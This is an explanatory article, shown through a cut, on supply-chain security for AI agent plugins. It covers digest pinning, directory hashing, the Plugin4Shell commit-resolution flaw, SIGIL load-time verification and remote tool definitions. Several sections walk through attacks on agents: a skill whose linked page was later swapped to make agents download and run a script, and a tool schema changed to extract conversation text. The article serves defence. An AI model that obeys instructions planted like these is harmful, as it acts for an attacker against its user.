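# Plugin provenance, digest pinning, capability manifests and evidence of unloading in AI agent runtimes

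## What agent plugins are and how they are loaded and removed

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the agent runtime or sometimes a harness, that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and sending requests over a network. A plugin is any component that the runtime loads after the runtime itself has been built, and its author is usually someone other than the runtime's developers. Plugins give an agent new abilities without changing the model. They also let their authors influence what the agent does, often on a machine that holds passwords and private documents. To control that influence, a runtime can use plugin provenance to help establish who published a plugin, digest pinning to fix exactly which bytes it loads, capability manifests to limit what the plugin may do, and unload records to support the claim that a removed plugin is gone.

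The model only reads and produces text. At each turn, the runtime gives it a context made up of standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. When the model's output contains a tool call, such as a request to read a file, the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the context. A plugin can therefore affect an agent by adding text to the context, which can change the model's tool calls, or by running code that acts directly. Many plugins do both.

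### Skills, tool servers and native code

A skill is a directory with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The directory can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

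A skill has no process of its own. The model follows the skill's instructions using the runtime's tools, and any scripts run through the agent's shell, so a skill has the same privileges as the agent. These privileges vary by product. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, a skill on the company's API runs in a container with no network access, while a skill in Claude Code, its coding agent, has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Li and colleagues point out that Claude Code also has optional isolation modes that restrict this access.

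A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. It may run on the user's machine, where the runtime starts it as a process, or on the publisher's machine, where the agent reaches it through a web address. A local server normally has the rights of the user who started the runtime. A remote server has no rights on the user's machine and gets only the data that the agent sends it and any credentials that the user has granted, but the user has no copy of its code to inspect.

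Native code plugins are modules that the runtime imports into its own process. OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, works this way. OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry* explains that the runtime calls each module's `register` function, which adds tools, hooks (functions that run at set moments), web routes and background services to a central registry. These plugins have the runtime's privileges. According to the copy of the documentation in openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, the plugins are not sandboxed, and a malicious one is equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside the process. In principle, such a plugin could alter the code that is supposed to check it.

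One package can hold more than one kind of plugin. Agent Plugins 1.0.0, a format from maintainers at Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, puts skills and the configuration for tool servers into a single directory. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, announced Google's support for the format and said that it omits an install mechanism, a permission model, sandboxing requirements and any verification of provenance. They defend the omission by saying that providers of code editors and managed enterprise platforms have different obligations to their users. That seems fair, but it means the same package can be well confined in one runtime and barely confined in another.

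A hypothetical plugin from a small software firm, invoice-totals, reads the invoices in one folder and posts their totals to one accounting service. Its SKILL.md tells the agent when and how to do the job. A script, `sum.py`, extracts the amounts and adds them up. A local tool server offers a single tool, `post_total`, which sends the result to the accounting service with the user's access token. The job requires access to only one directory and one host, but on an ordinary laptop with no sandbox, nothing described so far would stop the plugin from reading the rest of the disk.

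### From publication to loading

The firm would probably publish invoice-totals in a public registry, or just in a source repository. The registries are already large. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, had over 30,000 skills, and another marketplace, SkillsMP, had over 546,000.

Security review is less consistent. The major skill marketplaces don't require it before publication, according to Li and colleagues, though ClawHub runs automatic scans. Much of the reviewing is left to the person installing the plugin, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source by reading its bundled files. A review covers only the files as they were when the reviewer read them.

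Installing a plugin usually means approving it and copying its files into a directory that the runtime scans. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user chooses whether to install a plugin for all their projects, for everyone who works on a repository, or for themselves in that repository only. Li and colleagues identify a weakness in how skills are approved: the approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a version of its content, so anyone who later edits the skill inherits the approval. Some skills need no installation. The Agent Skills standard's guide for runtime developers describes scanning the project folder for skills, so a skill can arrive in a freshly cloned repository. The guide suggests loading such skills only when the user has marked the folder as trusted.

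To load a plugin, OpenClaw first reads its manifest, a machine-readable description, without running any of the plugin's code. It then rejects the plugin if its entry file lies outside the plugin's own directory or if any user of the machine could write to its path. For plugins that did not ship with OpenClaw, it also checks that the files belong to the current user or the administrator. It imports the module only after these checks. Because they cover only where the files are and who could have changed them, a malicious plugin with an acceptable location, ownership and permissions would pass.

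Installing an agent plugin is much like installing a package from npm or PyPI, which also copies strangers' code onto the user's machine. The main difference is that the prose in a skill changes what the agent does, because the model reads it as instructions, whereas the readme of an npm package has no effect on how the package runs.

### How a skill enters the context

A runtime with fifty skills would waste most of its context if it loaded them all in full, so skills load in stages. Anthropic gives approximate context use in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

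1. At startup the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, at about 100 tokens each.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the body of that SKILL.md into the context, typically under 5,000 tokens.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, the model reads those as it needs them. If they refer to a script, the model runs it, and only the script's output enters the context.

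With invoice-totals installed, the model's context includes one line about invoices in every session, relevant or not. When the user asks for the March total, the model opens SKILL.md, follows its instruction to run `sum.py`, and gets back only the resulting number, not the script's code.

The second stage depends on the model's judgement. Li and colleagues write it as a function r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's metadata (its name and description). The function returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. The user writes q and the skill's author writes m, so the author can word the description to match a great many requests. Li and colleagues overstate this control when they say that the author controls both inputs.

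Under the Agent Skills guide, a runtime may store the body of SKILL.md when it first discovers the skill, or read the file at each activation and pick up any edits made in between. The guide recommends exempting loaded skill instructions from the pruning that runtimes do when a conversation grows too long, because an agent that loses them midway gets worse at the task with no visible error.

### How a tool server lists its tools

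The runtime gets a tool server's list of tool definitions by sending it a `tools/list` request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, each definition includes a name, a prose description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. For `post_total`, the schema might specify a month and an amount. The runtime places the definitions in the model's context, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the runtime sends the server a `tools/call` request. The definition and the results returned by the server are the only information the model has about the tool.

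A server's list of tools can change after installation. The specification forbids a server from varying the list between connections, but allows it to vary over time and with the caller's credentials. In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, a single call to the tool `enable_reports` adds a second tool to the running server. A server that supports change notices should then send one, but only runtimes that have subscribed to such notices receive it. The notice contains no details, so the runtime has to request the list again to find out what changed.

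The definitions in the context can therefore lag behind the server's. Each list comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, suggesting how long a runtime can reuse its copy. Some runtimes have taken longer than that to update. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, users complain that the editor does not act on change notices mid-session.

The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. According to the release announcement, any request can now go to any instance of a server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A user who approves a remote tool server is in effect approving an address and whatever program responds there.

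### Update and removal

An update to a local plugin replaces files on the user's machine. The Agent Plugins specification requires runtimes to preserve a directory for the plugin's own data, such as caches and installed dependencies, across updates. According to OpenClaw's guide, the running process requests a restart after a new installation because it cannot safely reload modules it has already imported. When a publisher updates a remote tool server, no files change on the user's machine.

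A plugin can be removed by disabling it or uninstalling it. When an owner disables a plugin in a running OpenClaw, new agent turns get a tool list without it, but its files stay on disk. Uninstalling deletes the files, though the data directory may remain because the Agent Plugins specification permits the runtime to delete it at that point but does not require it to. If the user uninstalls invoice-totals halfway through a conversation, its instructions may still be in the context, and the totals it posted last month are still in the accounts.

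### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, and finding a second input to match a given file would take about 2^256. So if a file's digest matches one recorded earlier, the file is for all practical purposes the same one that was hashed then. The checklist for publishers of skill indexes at specification.website uses this test, which involves fetching each file, hashing it and comparing the result with the digest in the index. A match does not show who wrote the file or whether it is safe. The test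 also depends on getting the digest from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace both the file and the digest will pass it.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign a file, or in practice its digest, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if a single byte of the file has changed. A valid signature guarantees that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. It does not guarantee that the key belongs to the person the verifier has in mind, that the signer had not stolen the key, or that the file is current, because an old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature.

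### Four questions and four adversaries

A runtime that loads other people's plugins has four questions to answer about each one:

1. Are these the reviewed bytes?
2. Who made them?
3. What may they do?
4. Are they gone?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. The invoice-totals plugin, for example, could match its reviewed digest and carry a genuine signature from the firm, yet still have unrestricted access to the disk. It could also be tightly confined even though nobody knows who wrote it.

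How hard these questions are to answer depends on the adversary, and we consider four. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can neither break the cryptography nor alter the language model, and we assume the same of all four.

A malicious publisher may release a harmful plugin openly. Its digest matches and its signature is valid because the harmful version is the one the publisher released, so the defence has to come from reviewing the plugin and limiting what it may do. Wang and colleagues ran their detector over 150,108 skills from seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, or about one in 375. The true share is probably higher, since the detector will have missed some.

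Someone who takes over an honest publisher's account or repository inherits that publisher's reputation and every existing installation. If the attacker who breaks into the invoice firm also finds its signing key, the next release will carry a valid signature. A runtime pinned to the digest of the old release will reject the new one until somebody approves the update.

A compromised registry can serve different bytes from those the publisher uploaded, perhaps only to chosen users. A digest from the registry's own page does not help, because the attacker can change that too. A digest from a reviewer elsewhere, or a signature made with a key the registry does not hold, would expose the swap.

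The last adversary is a plugin that is already running. It has passed any checks and can act with the privileges it received. It may be able to rewrite other skills, or files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Runtimes load these files at startup as standing instructions, so the changes still apply in sessions where the plugin is never active. If the plugin is native code, it can also change the runtime's memory and logs, including the entry that records its own removal.

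## Digest pinning and when the digest must be checked

A pin lets a runtime confirm that the bytes it is about to load are the ones somebody reviewed. At review time, the reviewer or the marketplace records a digest or a Git commit identifier. Before loading the plugin, the runtime converts the directory it received into one string of bytes by an agreed method, computes the digest of that string, and refuses to load the plugin unless the result equals the recorded value. Without this check, the recorded value only specifies which version to request.

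### Versions, tags, commits and digests

People use the word "pinned" more loosely than this. They may have recorded any of four things, and it matters a great deal which.

| What the user records | Example | Who can put different bytes behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 1.4.0 | The publisher, unless the registry forbids reuse; the registry itself |
| Tag or branch | v1.4.0, main | Anyone who can push to the repository; the host |
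| Source commit | 40 hexadecimal characters | Nobody, without a SHA-1 collision |
| Content digest | 64 hexadecimal characters | Nobody, without a SHA-256 collision |

A version number is a string the publisher types. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code pins a plugin with a version field to that string, so users receive an update only when the string changes. If the invoice firm edits `sum.py` and forgets to change the version, existing users keep the old script, new users get the new one, and both groups have a plugin labelled 1.4.0. The npm registry prevents this by never letting a publisher reuse a version number.

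A tag is a label in a Git repository that points to a commit, and anyone with sufficient access can move it to another. In March 2025 an attacker did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 repositories used in their automated builds. The attacker moved its version tags to a malicious commit, which then ran in builds that referred to the component by tag but not in those that named an earlier commit. Branches move more often than tags because each new commit moves them. Red Hat (2026) warns plugin authors that a build that refers to a component at `@main` runs whatever is on that branch at the time.

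In the plugin marketplace catalogues that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot read, the `ref` field takes a branch or tag, and the `sha` field takes a full 40-character commit identifier. GitHub recommends `sha` for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves".

The catalogue that holds the pins can change, though. Anthropic lets a user fix a marketplace catalogue to a branch or tag but not to a commit, so the marketplace's owner, or someone who has taken over its repository, can replace a plugin's pin, and the runtime would then enforce the wrong one. OpenClaw's *CLI commands* describes an option that helps with this. A user who refreshes a hosted catalogue can supply a SHA-256 digest, and the command fails unless the downloaded catalogue matches it.

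### One digest for a directory

A hash function takes a single string of bytes, whereas a plugin is a directory of files. Joining the files end to end and hashing the result is not good enough, because moving a line from the end of one file to the start of the next would leave the joined string unchanged. The Go programming language's tools use a simple method that avoids this problem:

1. Hash each file with SHA-256.
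2. Write one line for each file, containing its digest, two spaces and its path.
3. Sort the lines by path.
4. Hash the resulting list.

Suppose invoice-totals consists of three files: SKILL.md, the tool server `server.py`, and `sum.py`. After the review, somebody changes `+=` to `-=` in `sum.py`. This one-byte change makes the script subtract invoices instead of adding them. The digests in this table are invented and shortened to eight characters.

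| File | Digest at review | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3f9a61c2 | 3f9a61c2 |
| server.py | b07d18e4 | b07d18e4 |
| sum.py | 5c42f9a0 | a96e0d1f |
| The whole list | e81b3d57 | 47c2b8f3 |

The runtime needs to store only e81b3d57 to detect the change. If the reviewer also kept the list, anyone can see that `sum.py` is the file to look at.

Everyone who computes the digest has to follow exactly the same rules, known as a canonical form. For example, sorting file names in byte order puts `SKILL.md` before `server.py`, because capital letters precede small ones, but a sort that ignores case puts `server.py` first and gives a different digest for identical files. Git can also change the digest by converting line endings when it writes text files on Windows, even though the words in `SKILL.md` stay the same.

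Archives cause similar trouble because a zip or tar file contains timestamps and its bytes depend on the compression program. In January 2023, GitHub changed how it compressed the source archives it generates on request. The files inside were the same, but the archives' digests changed, and builds that had pinned those digests failed. GitHub reversed the change the same day.

The rules also have to specify which files the digest covers. A runtime that hashes only the files on its recorded list will miss any added file, so it has to list the directory again at every check. But then a plugin that writes to its own directory will no longer match its pin. For example, if `server.py` imports `sum.py`, Python saves a compiled copy in a `__pycache__` folder. Excluding that folder from the digest is dangerous, because Python may run the compiled copy instead of the source, and an attacker could alter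 the copy without touching `sum.py`. It is safer to make the plugin's directory read-only and have the plugin write elsewhere. GitHub tells authors to use the Agent Plugins data directory for anything that changes at run time.

For larger directories, a tree of hashes (also called a Merkle tree) does the same job as the list. Git, for example, hashes each file, then hashes each folder as a list of the names and hashes inside it, up to the top folder. A commit identifier is the hash of a short record containing the top folder's hash, the previous commit's identifier, the author, the date and a message. A change to any file therefore changes every hash above it, including the commit's. Because the commit also covers the date and history, two commits can contain identical files and still have different identifiers. A tree also lets someone who has the top hash verify one file without hashing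 the rest. In a binary tree over 1,024 files, this takes ten other hashes.

### How much protection the hash gives

The strength of a pin depends on who is attacking it. An outsider who wants to replace an honest publisher's file has to match an existing digest. A malicious publisher has an easier task, because they can vary a harmless version and a harmful one until their digests collide, then submit the harmless one for review. Even so, finding a SHA-256 collision requires 2^128 attempts, which would take about 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts per second, roughly the speed of the entire Bitcoin network in 2025.

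Pinning to a Git commit gives less protection, because most repositories still use SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest after about 2^63 computations. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a collision between two messages that began with different text chosen by the attacker, and estimated that repeating the attack would cost about $45,000 in rented processors. Since 2017 Git has used a modified SHA-1 that detects and rejects inputs made with the known techniques. These attacks work only if the attacker creates both versions, and nobody has published a practical way to match the identifier of an existing commit the attacker did not help create.

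A SHA-1 commit is therefore still a good pin against outsiders, but a weaker one against a publisher who plans a swap before the review. Git can also create repositories that use SHA-256, but their 64-character identifiers do not fit the 40-character fields in the plugin catalogues. Shortened identifiers are useless as pins because the seven characters that Git often displays hold only 28 bits. An attacker could expect to match them after about 270 million attempts, which a laptop can make quickly.

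### How package managers pin

Package managers usually solve this problem with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each of a project's dependencies. npm's lockfile also records an address and a digest, normally SHA-512, for each package from the registry. When someone installs the project, npm hashes each archive and stops if one does not match. Python's pip has an optional mode, `--require-hashes`, that is stricter about coverage. It installs nothing unless every package, including indirect dependencies, has an exact version and at least one digest. A package may list several digests because one version often has different builds for different systems.

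A tag or a digest can identify a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs. A tag can later point to a different image. The digest is the SHA-256 hash of a short document that lists the hashes of the image's layers, so it covers the whole image, just as a Git commit covers a whole directory.

All these tools hash the bytes they receive, regardless of what the server was supposed to send. They handle packages that come directly from a Git repository least well. npm's lockfile records the commit, and pip's strict mode refuses the package because pip has no method for hashing a repository. Agent plugins often come from Git repositories, so the developers of agent runtimes faced this problem from the start.

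### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents installed pinned plugins without checking which code Git had put on the disk. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI each read a plugin's pinned commit from the marketplace catalogue, requested that commit from Git and then reported a successful installation.

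The design error was to treat a request for a commit as unambiguous. Git accepts either a name or a commit identifier in the same place, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git silently used the name when a request could be read either way. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to make the agent install different code. In a variant of the problem, Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a second lookup could then select the wrong one. The attack did not need a SHA-1 collision because none of the agents compared hashes.

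The runtime closes the hole with one check after Git has written the files. It compares the commit in the working directory with the pin and aborts if they differ. A content digest of the files would also have caught the swap, and it doesn't depend on how Git interprets a request.

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, but the attack can work even if the marketplace and the reviewer are both honest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways an attacker could gain control: the plugin's author turns malicious, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. There is reason to take the last two seriously, because AIR had earlier shown that it could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex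 update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin installed months before without the user doing anything.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fix | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June; the release notes do not mention it |
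| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The changelog has an entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts"; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No relevant changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE identifier, the standard public number for a vulnerability. Users who relied on Anthropic's release notes to decide whether to update would have seen no mention of this flaw. GitHub's position looks worse because its documentation still described commit pins as immune to branch moves in October, and it also lets Copilot users install plugins from any Git address.

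AIR has a commercial interest because it sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, and it reports that customers using them were unaffected. However, OpenAI's changelog entry supports the central finding, since it describes the same check that AIR said was missing. AIR's larger claims deserve more caution. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, although its own earlier takeover of 925 skills seems to have exploited one too.

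The headline figure of "millions of agents" also needs qualifying, because plugins hosted on GitHub were probably much less exposed. By AIR's account, GitHub is effectively the only host that rejects the ambiguous names the main variant depends on. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help with the Gemini CLI variant. AIR is right that the complete fix has to be in the agent, because the agent resolves the pin to files on disk.

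### Checking at install, at load or at each use

Even a correct check at installation covers only the files as they were at that moment. The plugin may then stay on disk for months, where the user, another program or another plugin can edit it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Package managers mostly don't protect against files changing after installation. Once npm or pip has verified an archive and unpacked it, Node.js and Python import the files without hashing them again. This is harder to defend for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent has tools for editing files and may follow instructions from a web page or a malicious skill. If it can write to its own plugin folder, it can change the plugins it loads later.

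Checking a digest only at installation would have almost no value for some plugins, because their files can change afterwards without an update. Anthropic says that when a user adds a marketplace from a local folder, Claude Code reads plugins listed by relative path directly from that folder. Edits take effect at the next session, even if the version stays the same. Copilot does the same with its equivalent of these plugins. Plugins from a hosted marketplace are safer because Claude Code copies them to a cache, so changes in the publisher's repository cannot reach the copy until the next update. But the cached copies are ordinary files in the user's home directory, so they can still be edited after installation.

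A check at load catches edits made since the last session. Claude Code already checks marketplace names this way. Anthropic reserves certain names, such as claude-plugins-official, to stop impersonation. Until version 2.1.205, a marketplace kept loading if it had registered its name before Anthropic reserved it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now checks reserved names every time it loads a marketplace. The same reasoning supports checking a plugin's bytes at every load.

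A load-time check has to cover the bytes the runtime uses. If the runtime hashes SKILL.md and then reopens the file to read it, somebody could change the file in between. The runtime can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and putting the same copy into the model's context.

Scripts are harder to check because the shell opens `sum.py` each time the agent runs it, perhaps hours after the plugin loaded. The runtime could hash the script immediately before every run, although the script could still change in the short time between the hash and the run. It could instead run the script from a copy that the agent can't modify. Linux also offers fs-verity, which makes a file read-only and stores a tree of hashes for it. The kernel then checks each block of the file as it reads that block from storage, so the check happens almost when the data is used.

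An ordinary laptop can compute SHA-256 at hundreds of megabytes per second, so hashing a 100-kilobyte skill takes a fraction of a millisecond. Checking skills and scripts only at installation is therefore hard to justify. A reasonable default would be to check the whole plugin at every load and each script again before it runs.

However often the runtime checks a native plugin's file, it can miss changes in behaviour, because a plugin already in memory can change what it does without modifying the file. With a remote tool server, the runtime has no file to hash. The next section covers remote servers and other content that arrives after loading.

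### A load-time check in detail

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, the most complete published design for checking skills at load. SIGIL is built to ensure that an agent loads exactly what auditors approved. At least five auditors vote on each skill after reviewing it, and votes from auditors with a good record count for more. If the weighted share of "safe" votes reaches a threshold, such as 60 per cent, the skill enters a registry in which any later alteration would be detectable. The Skill Verification Loader then controls what reaches the model.

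Each version of a skill has an identifier:

skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp)

The symbol ‖ means joining the fields together. Like a Git commit, the identifier covers a skill's history as well as its content, so the same files published twice get two identifiers. The registry can hold a skill as readable text, as encrypted text, or only as a hash, in which case the files stay on the developer's machine. Loading takes six steps:

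1. The user names a skill or gives its identifier, and the model passes the request to the loader.
2. The loader looks up the skill in the registry, and continues only if the auditors have approved it and the user has the right to use it.
3. The registry returns the text, the encrypted text or the hash. If the text is encrypted, the loader decrypts it and compares its hash with the recorded one.
4. If the registry holds only a hash, the loader computes the hash of the local file and aborts on a mismatch. It repeats this at every load.
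5. The loader compares the tools and data that the skill has declared it needs with those the user has authorised.
6. The loader places the verified skill in the model's context, along with its permitted actions.

The model selects which skill to request but cannot affect whether the loader checks it. Otherwise, a malicious skill already in the context might cause the model to skip the check for the next one.

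Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL with 1,079 skills collected from public sources. The local check added at most 0.495 milliseconds. Contacting the registry took longer, averaging 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds for the four storage systems they used, two of which were blockchains. Even the slowest system's delay would hardly be noticeable beside the seconds a model often takes to respond. A runtime could avoid most of the delay by keeping approved digests on the user's machine, but it would then receive changes to the list later.

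SIGIL stopped every attempt to tamper with a local skill, as a hash comparison should, so this result mainly shows that the software works. It stopped 95.1 per cent of "rug pulls", in which a publisher changes a skill after its approval. This rate is probably lower because a changed skill goes back to the auditors, who can misjudge it. The audit committee passed 1.5 per cent of malicious skills (its false-negative rate), and the loader would then verify those too.

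Step 3 is a weak point in the design. When the registry returns readable text, the loader does no further cryptographic check, because the identifier is supposed to guarantee the content. That guarantee holds only if the loader recomputes the identifier from the bytes that arrived. Otherwise it accepts whatever it receives, as the coding agents did in Plugin4Shell. Skipping the check is consistent with Shen and colleagues' assumption that nobody can tamper with the registry undetected, but a real runtime would often read the registry through somebody else's server. Recomputing the hash would take less than a millisecond.

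SIGIL also depends on every skill reaching the model through the loader. An AI provider may be able to ensure this for a service it hosts. It is much harder with a coding agent on a laptop, where the model can bypass the loader by reading any SKILL.md into its context with an ordinary file-reading command.

### Trust on first use

SIGIL requires a registry and a body of auditors, and most people installing a plugin have neither. A simpler method is trust on first use. The runtime records the digest of the first copy it receives and checks later copies against it. The remote-login program SSH has long done this with servers' keys. It prompts the user to accept an unfamiliar key once and displays a prominent warning if the key later changes.

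For invoice-totals, this method would reveal any change to the files after the first installation. It would not reveal that the plugin was malicious from the start, or that a compromised registry had replaced the first download. If the registry served a special version to only one user, that user's record would match it indefinitely. The method also cannot distinguish an honest update from a hijacked one, since both change the digest. A user who sees a warning with every weekly release will soon approve updates by habit.

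Many agents run in containers that start afresh for each task. If the record of a plugin's digest disappears with the container, the runtime treats every use as the first. The record should therefore be kept somewhere that lasts, such as the project's repository, as developers do with lockfiles. A lockfile is itself a form of trust on first use. When a developer first adds a package, npm records the digest that the registry supplies, and the rest of the team then relies on that developer's first download.

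Go extends the idea to all its users through a shared checksum database. When Go's tools download a public module (Go's term for a package) that the project has not used before, they compute its digest and compare it with the one in the database. The database is an append-only log built as a tree of hashes, and the tools check that the entry is in the log and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. All users therefore rely on the same first use, so a registry that served one victim a different copy would cause a mismatch. SIGIL's registry can run on a similar log, which would give skills comparable protection.

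A shared record can also preserve a bad first version. In 2025 the security company Socket reported on a malicious Go module named to imitate the popular database BoltDB. The attacker had published it in 2021, waited for Go's public mirror to store a copy, and then moved the tag in the source repository to harmless code. For more than three years, anyone who reviewed the repository at that tag saw nothing wrong, while Go's tools by default downloaded the malicious version from the mirror and confirmed that its digest was correct.

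## Instructions, tool definitions and dependencies that a file digest does not cover

Pinning relies on the assumption that a plugin will behave as it did under review if its bytes haven't changed. This is nearly true of `sum.py`, the script in invoice-totals, so long as it uses only Python's standard library. The assumption fails when part of a plugin's behaviour comes from somewhere else, such as a web page, a remote server, a package registry or the language model. The runtime can then find every file unchanged at every load and still do something that nobody reviewed.

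### Instructions behind a link

AIR, the security company behind Plugin4Shell, demonstrated the problem with web pages in June 2026. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) describes what AIR did next:

1. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the repository's reputation.
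2. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai, a domain that AIR owned. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA.
3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

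A digest pin would not have helped, because the swap did not change the skill's files. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined SKILL.md in September, when it was still in the marketplace's repository, and found no malicious line in it. The file told the agent to rely on the linked documentation, whose address was the only thing wrong, and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Both instructions would be sensible in an honest skill.

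AIR counted about 26,000 agents from the emails it received and says some belonged to corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed either claim, and both The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advise scepticism because of AIR's commercial interest. The skill's page on a public registry, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 39,900 installs, which is some indirect support. But an install does not mean that an agent opened the link, let alone that it did so after the swap.

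Gen Agent Trust Hub's April scan, *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated a copy of the skill safe and wrongly identified stitch-design.ai as the vendor's own domain. A better scanner could have caught that mistake, but no scan in April could have examined a page that AIR had not yet written.

However, a scan in ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) rated a nearly identical skill suspicious, partly because the agent might install software from a source that the registry entry did not specify. That skill may not have been AIR's, because the copy of its text in Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer* links to a different look-alike domain, google-stitch.com.

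According to *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of skill marketplaces, 17.7 per cent of the skills on ClawHub fetch untrusted third-party content. The survey also found that 2.9 per cent fetch code or instructions from a remote address and act on them, compared with 21 per cent of known malicious samples. This behaviour is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor test on its own, since most malicious samples do not do this and some legitimate skills do.

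An author can also create this gap by accident. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found that domains skill authors had used as placeholders led to scam pages. The redirects were cloaked so that only some visitors saw them, and a reviewer who opened the link might have found nothing wrong. Authors can avoid this problem by using example.com, which internet standards bodies reserve for use as a placeholder.

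*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to inspect a skill's external addresses along with its files. This is worth doing, but like any review, it can be out of date the next day if a linked page changes. There are three stronger remedies.

The publisher can copy the linked documentation into the plugin, which programmers call vendoring. The plugin's digest then covers the text, and the agent does not need the link. But the copy goes out of date, and the publisher has to release a new version of the plugin to update it.

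If the text has to stay elsewhere, the plugin can record a digest beside each link, and the runtime can refuse any page that does not match. Web browsers already do this for scripts under the Subresource Integrity standard. The method suits files that rarely change. An ordinary web page may include a date or an advertisement that changes its digest on every visit, and even a corrected spelling mistake would stop the skill from working. The runtime would also have to check anything the agent downloads by following instructions on the page.

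Blocking all fetches closes the hole but disables skills that need live information. If invoice-totals looked up exchange rates, a digest recorded last month would not match today's rates. A list of permitted sites is a compromise, but it would probably not have stopped AIR, because a reviewer who mistook stitch-design.ai for Google's site would have put it on the list.

### Changed tool definitions

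With a remote tool server, the runtime has no files to hash, but it can hash the tool definitions it receives. This guards against one form of what *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls a rug pull, in which a provider maliciously changes a tool after the user has approved it. Suppose the invoice firm moves its tool server from the user's laptop to its own machines. The user approves `post_total` with two arguments, a month and an amount. A month later the definition has a third argument, described as "recent messages, for context", and a model that fills it in sends the firm part of the user's conversation.

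A runtime can detect the new argument by hashing the definition as follows:

1. Take the definition exactly as it arrived from the server, including any fields the runtime does not recognise.
2. Replace each internal reference in the schemas with the text it refers to, and reject references to outside documents.
3. Sort the fields into a fixed order and standardise the spacing between them.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest and store it with the user's approval.
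5. Repeat these steps whenever a new list arrives, and withhold any tool whose digest has changed until the user approves it again.

If a runtime hashes only a tool's name and description, which approval dialogs typically show, it will not detect changes to the definition's other fields. These can include a display title, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads data". Some runtimes use the annotations to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

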